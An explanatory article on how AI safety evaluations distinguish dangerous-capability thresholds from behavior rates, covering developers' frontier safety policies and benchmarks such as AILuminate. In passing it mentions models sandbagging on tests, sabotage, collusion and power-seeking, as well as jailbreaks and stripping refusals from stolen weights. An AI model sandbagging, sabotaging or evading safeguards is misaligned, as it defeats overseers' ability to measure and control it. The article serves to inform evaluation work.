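# Capability Thresholds and Behavior Rates in AI Safety Evaluation

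## What the two kinds of test measure

Developers, academic researchers and government institutes test large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, for their potential to cause harm. The results help developers decide whether to release a model and with what protections. Some tests measure a dangerous capability, meaning the best performance that anyone in a given position could get out of the model on a task such as planning a cyberattack. Evaluators try hard to get the model to do the task and report whether it can. Other tests estimate a behavior rate, the share of ordinary conversations in which the model does a particular kind of harm. This rate is an average over what people actually ask of the model.

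### Sampling, refusals and graders

The same language model can refuse a prompt one time and give a harmful answer the next, because its output is partly random. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely candidates.

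In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often models respond differently to the same harmful request. Larsen gave four small open models 876 harmful requests, twenty times each, across four temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests drew different types of reply (refusal, partial answer, full answer) on different tries. One request for harmful instructions got three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones. By Larsen's measure, 89% of the requests for copyrighted text were unstable, while none of the fifteen requests about self-harm were. The leading commercial systems also respond with some randomness, but they are far larger than these models, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to them.

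After a model has learned from a huge body of text, developers train it further to decline certain requests. This refusal training changes how the model tends to respond, but it doesn't necessarily remove what it learned earlier. For testing, some developers keep a helpful-only version, which never went through refusal training. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments that developers of general-purpose AI can sign, asks them to give evaluators the version with the fewest protections, such as a helpful-only version.

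A grader also has to decide which replies count as harmful. The grader may be a person but is often another language model with written instructions. Larsen gave two model graders the same instructions. They chose the same label 89% of the time, and swapping one for the other raised the share of wavering requests for Llama 3.1 8B from 27% to 32%. A model's measured rate of harm is therefore the rate at which a particular grader labeled its replies harmful.

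Developers publish many of these results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a model's release. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers the model's capabilities first, then tests of safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty, and safety when the model acts as an agent. A system card can therefore contain very different kinds of percentages close together.

### Catastrophic risk and present harm

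Evaluators also sort harms by size. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) sets the threshold for an extreme risk at tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy sets a lower threshold for catastrophe, at thousands of deaths, with a similar sum of money. The policy counts only devastation that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened otherwise. The *Code of Practice* names four risks of this class: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of whole populations or of powerful decision-makers; and loss of human control over a model.

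Present harm is injury that people suffer now, in ordinary use. It can come from bad medical advice, encouragement of self-harm or discriminatory answers. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the appropriate dose of a drug. The request is innocent, but a wrong answer can put someone in hospital. No single case is close to a catastrophe, but many together may cause deaths.

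### The two quantities

The per-prompt harm probability, p(x), is the chance that one sampled reply to a prompt x shows the harmful behavior. The direct way to estimate it is to sample many replies to x and count how many are harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call p(x) the "elicitation probability" and find that it is small but above zero for many prompts. Even a jailbreak (a prompt written to get past refusals) that seems to fail may work once in a few hundred tries.

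Write D for the distribution of typical traffic, the mix of requests that a deployed model receives. The behavior rate R is the average of p(x) over D:

R = Σ D(x) · p(x)

D(x) is the share of traffic that prompt x makes up, so the sum gives more weight to prompts that users send more often and none to prompts that nobody sends, however badly the model would answer them. When the unit is a whole conversation, x is the user's situation and opening request, and p(x) is the chance that the behavior occurs anywhere in the conversation.

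For capability, let e be an elicitation setup: one particular choice of prompts, tools, number of attempts, extra training and so on. Let s(e) be the model's score on a set of dangerous tasks under that setup. Let E(a) be all the setups that some actor a could afford. Then the capability C that matters for this actor is

C(a) = the highest s(e) for any e in E(a)

and the evaluator compares it with a threshold T, which the developer set in advance and which triggers stronger safeguards or a new risk assessment. Traffic appears nowhere in this formula. If one setup in a thousand lifts the score above T, and the actor could find that setup and pay for it, the model is over the threshold. The 999 failures subtract nothing.

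The formula needs to name an actor because actors differ in skill and money. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington policy institute, points out that the same model creates very different risks depending on whether its user is a novice, a trained expert, a well-equipped organization or a state program, since each starts with different resources. The *Code of Practice* likewise tells developers to match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the scenario under study. The description of an actor can be quite concrete, as in the Code's security provisions, where one class of attacker is roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to a million euros on a single operation.

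The tasks behind s(e) are usually stand-ins as well. Evaluators cannot have a model help release a pathogen to see whether it would work, so they use safe or simpler proxy tasks. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026), a biochemist's essay on reading such results, gives an example from biology. Spotting errors planted in published laboratory protocols does not show that a model can help someone rescue a failed experiment. The abilities may overlap, but inferring one from the other requires separate evidence.

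### An invented model

Suppose a chatbot serves 50 million conversations a day and gives harmful medication advice in 0.02% of them, such as recommending too high a dose or failing to warn about two drugs that people should never combine. Then R is 0.0002, which comes to 10,000 conversations a day (50 million × 0.0002). Evaluators also give the model 40 expert-level tasks as proxies for steps toward a catastrophic attack. It completes none of them by default and 14 after elicitation.

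Nobody could infer either result from the other. The day's 50 million conversations may include nothing like the 40 tasks, in which case even a complete record of them would not show that the model can complete 14. Likewise, the task score doesn't show how often the model gives bad medication advice. If the developer halves that rate, 5,000 fewer people a day receive bad advice, and the model may still complete 14 tasks.

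Whether 14 is alarming depends on the threshold, T. The model has crossed it if T is 10 tasks. If T is 20, the model stays below it on the setups the evaluators tried, though a setup they missed could only raise the maximum.

The rate of 0.02% is also compatible with different models. One model might always give a wrong answer to a question that opens one conversation in 5,000, so that p(x) = 1 for those conversations and 0 for all others. Another might go wrong 2% of the time on a question that opens one conversation in 100. In either case, 10,000 people a day get bad advice, but the developer could correct the single reliable error far more easily than an occasional lapse across half a million conversations.

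### Three distinctions that people run together

Safety tests can differ in three ways: whether they concern catastrophic or everyday harm, whether they measure capability or propensity, and whether they look at the worst case or the average. People often treat these as one distinction, grouping catastrophe with capability and the worst case, and everyday harm with propensity and averages, but where a test falls on one doesn't determine where it falls on the others.

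A model's capability is what it can achieve, and its propensity is what it tends to do. CSIS explains that the two are independent by discussing alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. A model may obediently help a malicious user do harm, which makes it dangerous but not misaligned, while another may break rules in an attempt to be helpful and pose no great danger. This independence makes low scores harder to interpret. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a system with high communication skills and little tendency to manipulate, which is likely to do worse on persuasion tasks because of its propensity. The invented model's score of 0 out of 40 is similarly ambiguous, because refusal and inability both produce a zero. Elicitation resolved the ambiguity for 14 of the tasks but not for the other 26.

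Many results can be summarized by their maximum or their average, whether they measure a capability or a propensity. Jones and colleagues define "worst-query risk" as the largest p(x) among some number of prompts. This maximum describes a propensity, because the aim is to find the prompt on which the model behaves worst, not to improve its performance. The two versions of the medication chatbot have the same average but worst-query risks of 1 and 0.02. Capability is often reported as an average. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores 62.5% on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems. That score is a mean over problems, so it doesn't show which ones the model can't solve.

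Jones and colleagues use "behavior frequency" to mean the share of prompts whose p(x) exceeds some cut-off, which is different from the behavior rate R. The chatbot with the reliable error and the chatbot with occasional lapses give bad advice to the same number of people, but with the cut-off at one half, the first has a behavior frequency of 0.02% and the second has a behavior frequency of zero.

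The severity of a harm does not determine whether to measure capability or propensity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the chance of catastrophe from misaligned models and relies on propensity as much as on capability. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, which depends partly on what the models tend to do. Ordinary harms can come from a lack of capability, as when a chatbot recommends the wrong dose because it cannot convert milligrams to millilitres. Shevlane and colleagues call this kind of failure incompetence and leave it to existing tests of accuracy and robustness.

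### Where the split came from, and where it lies now

In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes, gave this distinction its standard form. They proposed dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations, which test whether it has the propensity to do so. Existing tests at the time measured gender and racial bias, truthfulness, toxicity and the recitation of copyrighted text, and very few addressed extreme risk.

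Both proposals were about extreme risk, so the 2023 paper is weak support for the idea that capability tests are for catastrophic harm and propensity tests are for everyday harm. It did put capability first in another way, arguing that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Propensity is considered afterwards, when the developer still wants to deploy such a model and has to show that it will behave safely.

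Evaluators today make much the same distinction. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's risk assessment of a coding model, separates the tasks a model can complete from the behaviors it may exhibit while completing them. The *Code of Practice* lists fourteen capabilities and ten propensities separately. The propensities include hallucination and discriminatory bias as well as power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems, so here too the distinction has little to do with severity.

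The terms for the two kinds of test are less settled than the distinction between them. Anthropic uses "safety eval" to mean a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, not of its specific capabilities. Other writers use "safety evaluation" for both kinds of test, so readers have to check what the evaluators did to know which quantity they estimated.

Voudouris and colleagues accept the terms "capability" and "propensity" but object to how they are usually measured. They define a capability as the way a model's success changes as a task becomes more demanding, and a propensity as the way its behavior changes with incentives, such as a user's apparent need or signs that someone is watching. They compare both to the fragility of a glass, which is measured by finding the force that breaks it. An average over a convenient set of questions, or a single spectacular failure under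 attack, does not show how a model responds as demands or incentives change. This is a persuasive account of what a science of AI behavior would need, and it identifies a real limit of the rate R, which changes with the traffic even if the model stays the same. But someone who wants to know how many people received dangerous advice yesterday needs a rate that reflects yesterday's traffic.

Their other demand, which is easier to meet, is that an evaluator specify which system the number describes, whether the number is R or C(a). They note that a fragile glass in a padded box is still fragile, though the box may keep it from ever breaking. For the invented model, the 0 out of 40 describes the product as users meet it, with its refusals and filters in place, while the 14 describes the same underlying model after whatever changes the evaluators had made to it.

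## Why catastrophic-risk assessment asks whether a model can do something at all

Evaluators who assess catastrophic risk usually begin with the capability C(a), the best that a given actor could get from a model, and focus less on how the model behaves with ordinary users. They do so for five reasons. First, a single success may cause all of the harm. Second, a hostile user chooses the prompts and can try many times. Third, refusals keep the behavior rate low, but they can fail or disappear. Fourth, catastrophes have been too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency by counting. Fifth, a model that cannot do the dangerous thing is safe in that respect, whatever its tendencies. Each reason has exceptions, and in those cases a yes-or-no question about capability is misleading.

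### One success may be the whole harm

A developer can halve the harm from bad medication advice by halving its rate, but has no such partial remedy once its model has helped someone release a pathogen. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for managing its most serious risks, ChatGPT's maker OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel it at once or no feasible remedy would exist. The risk must also be plausible, measurable, severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about in the same way with the tools of, say, 2021.

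Political persuasion did not fit these criteria, and OpenAI removed it from the Framework. OpenAI argues in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a companion document for complying with Californian and European law, that monitoring after release suits influence operations better than testing before it. That seems right, because an influence campaign needs many messages, and a developer who notices it can stop it partway.

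Many of the catastrophes that qualify are less sudden than the premise suggests, because they require a long chain of steps to succeed. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons divide the work into five stages, from ideation to release. Suppose a project has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It would complete all 20 about once in a million attempts (0.5^20). Reporting only that the model "can" do every step would therefore badly mislead readers about the danger, even though the statement is true.

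Whether the low figure is reassuring depends on whether the attacker can notice a mistake and repeat the step. With ten independent tries at each step, the chance of getting through the whole chain becomes

(1 − 0.5^10)^20 ≈ 0.98

A person debugging attack code on their own computer can retry fairly freely, but retrying is harder when a failed intrusion alerts the victim or a failed experiment wastes a month's work. Retries also don't help if the model makes the same mistake at the same step every time. Reliability therefore belongs in the definition of the capability, and OpenAI has begun to include it. Its 2026 risk tiers mention consistency across a cyber operation and refer to the complex tasks a model can complete "reliably". These thresholds still concern what a model can do at its best, but a single lucky run is not enough to cross them.

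### A hostile user chooses the prompts

An attacker's prompts make up almost none of the traffic behind the behavior rate R. Imagine a jailbreak that draws out dangerous help once in 500 tries, so that p(x) = 0.002, and one person who sends it 1,000 times. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.002)^1000 ≈ 0.86

On a service with 50 million conversations a day, those 1,000 requests would yield about two harmful replies, or 0.000004% of a day's conversations. An average over ordinary users would barely change, but the attacker would probably have an answer.

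Someone who gets a dangerous answer from a model still needs a motive, materials and practical skill to carry out an attack, and few people have all three. OpenAI gives this kind of reason for listing nuclear weapons among the risks it studies rather than those it tracks with thresholds. Basic information about weapon design is public, but building a working weapon takes classified expertise, fissile material and specialized equipment, none of which a chatbot can provide. Model capability is one factor in the risk, and for nuclear weapons it may not be the limiting one.

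Developers deal with this by specifying in the threshold who the actor is and what that actor lacks. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives novices, people with only a basic technical background, meaningful help toward creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. Such a model supplies skill, so attackers' lack of skill no longer protects people as it did. Attackers would still need motive and materials, which a capability test doesn't measure, so a model could remain above the threshold for years without anyone using it in an attack.

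Threat models do include frequencies, such as the number of people who have the motive and lack only the skill. OpenAI describes the danger at its High level for biology as a rise in the "likelihood and frequency" of terror attacks. Anthropic reasoned in a similar way in May 2025, when it decided that one of its security standards need not cover sophisticated insiders. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the biological threat in question involved large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them that access. But these frequencies depend on how many people are dangerous and how likely they are to succeed, and a sample of typical traffic is a poor source for estimating either.

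### Refusals can fail or disappear

Refusal training can leave a model's capability intact, and jailbreaks get around it. Anyone with modest resources and a published or stolen copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can train the refusals away. For this reason, OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities on a version that almost never refuses, and it may also test the model after further training if it plans to release the weights. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise covers misuse of both stolen and deployed models.

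However, refusal training is only one safeguard, and others can work when it fails. Since May 2025, Anthropic has run protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) on relevant models. They include classifiers, separate models that screen requests and replies for help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, judges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company became more robust to jailbreaks on these subjects than it would have without such a policy. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented an earlier security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both companies are judging their own work, but it would be wrong to assume that a determined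 user can defeat every safeguard.

Even a good safeguard protects only the copy of the model it is applied to. Classifiers on a company's servers cannot prevent misuse of stolen weights, and Anthropic (2026), announcing its new policy, cited the research institute RAND's finding that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Safeguards also need upkeep. Karnofsky lists the work the classifiers required: fitting them into production systems, keeping their costs down, updating them, helping customers they blocked by mistake, ruling on requests for exemptions, and getting partner platforms to run them too. A lapse in any of these could give someone access to the unguarded model. A developer can know what that person would gain only by measuring what the model can do without safeguards.

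Safeguards also have drawbacks, which is another reason to find out first whether a model needs them. According to Axios, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its limits on the hacking abilities of Astra, a model it released in September 2026, would also block some legitimate work by defenders. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs.

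### Catastrophes leave too few cases to count

A developer can estimate how often a chatbot gave bad medical advice last month by sampling that month's conversations. The same method would put the rate of AI-assisted pandemics at zero, even on the day before the first one. The absence of incidents with weaker models is also poor evidence about a stronger model that can do something new. OpenAI notes in a footnote that experience with deployed models is an important source of information about existing risks, but that new risks may call for safeguards against harms "that have never been realized".

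Past events can still inform risk assessment. Cyberattacks, for example, happen every day, and people can count them. When Google decides whether to accept the remaining risk from a model with dangerous capabilities, it considers how often related events have occurred and how severe they were. Such counts help most with familiar attacks that AI makes cheaper or more common, and least with unprecedented attacks, which are often the ones that could do the most harm.

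The shortage of cases is a problem for capability testing too. An evaluator can set the threshold T at 20 tasks out of 40, but nobody can check that figure against a history of models that did and did not lead to attacks, so it rests on expert judgment about what an attacker would need. Evaluators test capability because they have too few cases to measure the rate of catastrophe, but that doesn't mean the tests are accurate.

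### A model that cannot do it is safe in that respect

If a model really lacks the ability to help make a biological weapon, neither jailbreaking it nor stealing its weights will provide that help, and it doesn't matter whether the model would have been willing. No other argument for safety covers so much with so few assumptions about users or the model's motives. Google bases its policy on this argument, treating a model below all of its thresholds as an acceptable risk because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models' own limitations had, until then, given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked.

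A failed test does not prove that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound because people keep inventing better tools and prompts after the test. A model might also be sandbagging, in which case OpenAI's policy allows for a deliberately high estimate of its abilities. A safety margin helps with both problems, but developers don't know how wide to make it. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold buffer for further scaling, but the company dropped this in October 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support confident predictions about the buffer's size.

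The clearest argument for safety, that a model can't do something dangerous, also becomes harder to make as each generation of models fails fewer of the tests. Anthropic (2026), in the public log of changes to its policy, recorded in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would have liked. A developer that has relied on inability alone has no other argument once it can't make this one, which is a good reason to prepare safeguards early. The question is still worth asking, because a developer starts to need those safeguards when it can no longer show inability.

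### OpenAI's levels

The leading developers' policies apply this reasoning by requiring tests for dangerous capabilities and stronger safeguards if a model has them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies and found that most set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven addressed elicitation, which is a serious gap because a threshold is of little use if testers can compare it with a score they got without trying to bring out the model's full ability.

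OpenAI's Framework has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing kind of danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level opens a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have the safeguards in place during development.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the whole production cycle without people |
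| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

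OpenAI's commitments are far less exact than these definitions. The company promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and an internal group advises its leadership on whether it has. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a commentary published the same week as the framework, complained that the company named no level of assurance for its safeguards and so committed itself to little. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it acknowledges the change, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

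Astra tested how OpenAI would apply the upper level. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to revise the text before any model reached that level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. Eleven days later, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. On September 3, the company released the model broadly with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

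OpenAI released the model less than four weeks after the first warning. The threshold changed how OpenAI secured, monitored and launched the model, but it did not prevent the public release. The policy was not intended to make a developer stop at the "Critical" level.

### Google's critical capability levels

Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, it traces the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and identifies the minimum abilities the model would need. It sets these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and, unlike OpenAI, harmful manipulation. Its testers run "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, which should trigger before the model reaches the critical level and before the next full round of tests would catch it. Once a model is above the critical level, Google has to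 assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, using a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of its capability thresholds to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. In April 2026, it added a lower set, called tracked capability levels, for risks that are significant but not yet severe. Together, these changes replaced a single threshold with a graded scale in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April version, also notes a stricter security standard against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

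Google's tests for misuse have to be conservative, because attackers may put far more effort into drawing out a capability than the company's evaluators do. Google makes an exception for its threshold on speeding up AI research. It doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google itself to do this with its models, so it can look at its own progress as well as at tests. When the actor in C(a) is the developer, a record of everyday use is good evidence of capability.

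### Anthropic's move to risk reports

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It committed the company to apply certain safeguards if a model reached a certain capability, and not to train or deploy the model without them. Version 3.0, in force since February 24, 2026, keeps the capability conditions but loosens what Anthropic commits to do when a model meets them.

The new policy has four thresholds. One covers helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers helping expert teams make new ones that could do far more damage than COVID-19. A third covers models that people rely on so heavily, and that have such wide access, that they could plausibly commit sabotage that later leads to catastrophe. The fourth is automated research, which Anthropic defined as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018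 to 2024 pace, into one.

For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry. Under the recommendations, a developer should give "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, but it does not promise unconditionally to follow its own recommendations. It will delay a highly capable model to meet them if it has a clear lead, and will delay to match its competitors if all of them have strong protections. Otherwise, it has to explain itself. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report covering its models' capabilities, behavior and safeguards. In the report, Anthropic estimates the overall risk and argues that the benefits justify it.

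Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. The most relevant to capability is that the thresholds turned out to be blurred. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large trial in a working laboratory to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end. The company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would prompt governments to act, but they moved slowly. It had come to believe, too, that one company could not provide the safeguards its higher levels required. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

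Karnofsky adds a reason that is less flattering to the company. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to slow down or pause alone. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its systems lacked the capabilities in question, though he doesn't believe the company made any unreasonable decisions. His account is valuable because it comes from an insider. It also applies to every developer that scores its own tests, since the more a developer stands to lose by finding a capability, the more tempted it is to conclude that the model lacks it.

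Critics accept much of this diagnosis but doubt that the new policy is the right response. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund (2026) worry that without the pledge to pause, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use its example as an excuse. They note that Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks from the list without explanation, along with references to cyber operations. It also removed a lower threshold for AI research, at which a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Even so, they came to view the policy more favorably as they studied it, because the old pledge had an escape clause, they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, its existing protections remain, and the new reports cover some models that it uses only internally.

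The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is much harsher. He objects that the policy has no gate before a release and no red lines, and that Anthropic decides for itself whether its argument is strong. A company that badly wants to release a model, he writes, can always make a case that convinces itself. Williams and Freund share his worry about Anthropic judging its own argument, and Karnofsky's account makes that worry harder to dismiss. Version 3.0 reduces the consequences of an unwelcome finding, which should make reports more honest, but the people who make the finding still work for the company that faces those consequences.

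Later versions address some of these problems. Version 3.1, from April 2026, states that Anthropic can still pause whenever it sees fit and clarifies that the research threshold means a doubling in the progress of AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's governing bodies, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. This is a check on Anthropic's self-assessment, though a weaker one than a review before every release. Version 3.3, from May, revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

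### After a model has crossed the threshold

Asking whether a model can do something doesn't distinguish between models that can. OpenAI's 2025 Framework has no level above Critical, so a successor to Astra with twice its hacking ability would get the same cybersecurity rating. The answer also doesn't show how dangerous a model is in practice. More than nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk they addressed was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that would come early enough to prevent danger and late enough to persuade the world.

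Once a model crosses a capability threshold, a capability test can no longer justify releasing it. For models above its misuse thresholds, Google considers the strength of the safeguards, the scope of the release, what other public models can already do, and the record of related events. Propensity also matters when the danger is the model's own conduct. Google can accept a model that has reached its tracked level for misalignment if the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. Anthropic expects the argument against sabotage to start with what its models cannot do, and later to rely on monitoring and on evidence that they don't tend to deceive. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) covers research, internal use and public release, with containment in the first stage and alignment tests and close monitoring in the second.

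Developers still need capability tests for thresholds their models have not yet crossed. For example, they might test whether a model that can help a novice make a known weapon can also help an expert make a new one. Once a model crosses a threshold, developers need to know how often its safeguards fail under attack and how often it misbehaves when nobody is attacking it.

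## Why present-harm testing asks how often harm occurs

A chatbot that recommends too high a dose of a painkiller endangers one person. Such errors become a public problem when they are repeated, so evaluators who study present harm usually estimate the behavior rate R. Their argument has five premises: each harm is limited, and the harms add up; nearly every model can cause them; most of the people at risk are not attacking the system; preventing more harm tends to mean refusing more legitimate requests; and the events are common enough to count. Bad medication advice fits all five fairly well, but other everyday harms fit some of them badly.

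### Limited harms that add up

Let N be the number of conversations a day and s the average severity of a harmful one. The expected harm is then

H = N × R × s

The invented chatbot gives harmful medication advice in 10,000 conversations a day. Most users who receive it will notice the mistake, ignore the advice or come to no harm. If one in 1,000 is hospitalized, s is 0.001 hospital stays per harmful conversation and H is ten stays a day. Halving the rate of harmful advice would prevent five stays a day, provided the remaining errors are as serious as before.

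That proviso matters because R gives a wrong vitamin dose the same weight as a wrong insulin dose. If an update removed 9,000 vitamin errors a day but added 100 insulin errors, R would fall by 89%, and more people might die. Evaluators can guard against this by estimating a separate rate for each level of severity.

Adding up the harms also treats them as separate events. Thirty people who each see a chatbot agree with their delusion once are probably in less danger than one person who sees it agree every day for a month, though both cases add thirty bad replies to the total.

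### Situation and response

The rate has two parts: how often a risky situation arises, and how often the model responds badly in it. If S stands for the risky situation,

R = P(S) × P(harm | S)

Here P(S) is the share of conversations in which the situation arises, and P(harm | S) is the share of those in which the model does the harm. In the version of the invented chatbot that lapses occasionally, 1% of conversations concern medication, each with one question and one reply, and 2% of the replies are harmful. Then

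R = 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 0.02%

which is 10,000 harmful replies to 500,000 medication questions a day. The formula is complete in this case because the chatbot can give bad medication advice only when medication comes up. For a harm that could occur in any conversation, such as insulting the user, an evaluator would have to add the cases outside S.

The first factor mostly describes users, and the second describes the model. If medication questions double in flu season, R doubles to 0.04% even though the model hasn't changed. If an update then halves the share of bad replies, R returns to 0.02%, and someone who looks only at R would conclude that nothing had changed. The factors can also affect each other. A chatbot that keeps refusing medical questions will drive those users elsewhere, which lowers P(S). A chatbot that flatters lonely people may create some of the attachment that evaluators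 later count as a risky situation.

A benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts) made up of risky requests measures how often a model fails in risky situations, but not how often those situations arise. At 50 million conversations a day, a 2% failure rate on medication prompts means 10,000 harmful replies a day if such questions open 1% of conversations, and 100 if they open 0.01%. The measured failure rate is accurate only if the test prompts resemble what users write. A test author may ask directly about two drugs, while a real user mentions one of them in passing in a long message about something else.

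AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, grades AI systems on how often their replies violate its standard. It covers twelve kinds of hazard, and a set of safety models labels each reply as violating or not. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a system gets an overall grade and a grade for each hazard, based on how its percentage of violating replies compares with a reference system's. The reference is a composite of the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. "Very Good" means less than half as many violations as the reference, "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many, "Fair" means more than one and a half times as many, and "Poor" means more than three times as many. For example, if the reference violates the standard on 2% of prompts, a "Good" system does so on 1% to 3%.

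These grades measure the model, not its users, and they mainly show how it compares with small, freely available competitors. A buyer can use them to choose between two chatbots, but not to work out how many people either one harms. MLCommons also limits the test to one prompt and one reply, which excludes hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions.

### Nearly every model can do it

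MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* gives a fixed cut-off for the top AILuminate grade, "Excellent", of fewer than 0.1% violating replies, so even the ideal allows some violations. People ask a large service so many different questions that it will produce almost any ordinary harm sooner or later.

Suppose two chatbots each answer a million medication questions. One gives a harmful reply once in 100 times and the other once in 100,000, so the first will give about 10,000 harmful replies and the second about ten. Both can give harmful medication advice, but the first does so a thousand times as often.

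Developers' own results show the same thing on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 compares five Claude models on harmful requests in sixteen policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company places before each conversation), the models avoided facilitating the harm in 94.67% to 97.09% of replies, so all five would have failed a test that allowed no harmful replies.

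Asking whether a model can cause a harm does distinguish models when one of them lacks the means. Claude models produce only text, so they can't themselves generate a fake nude photograph of a classmate, and there is no need to estimate how often they do. Few everyday harms are like this, because any model that can write can produce insults, false statements and bad advice.

### Most users are not attackers

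Someone who asks a chatbot about a medication dose wants the right answer and has no reason to search for a wording that makes the model fail. The model's average performance on the questions that people like them ask is therefore a better guide to their risk than its worst reply to any possible prompt. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on the AILuminate safety benchmark under standard use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. The standard-use ratings are the relevant ones for the person asking about a dose.

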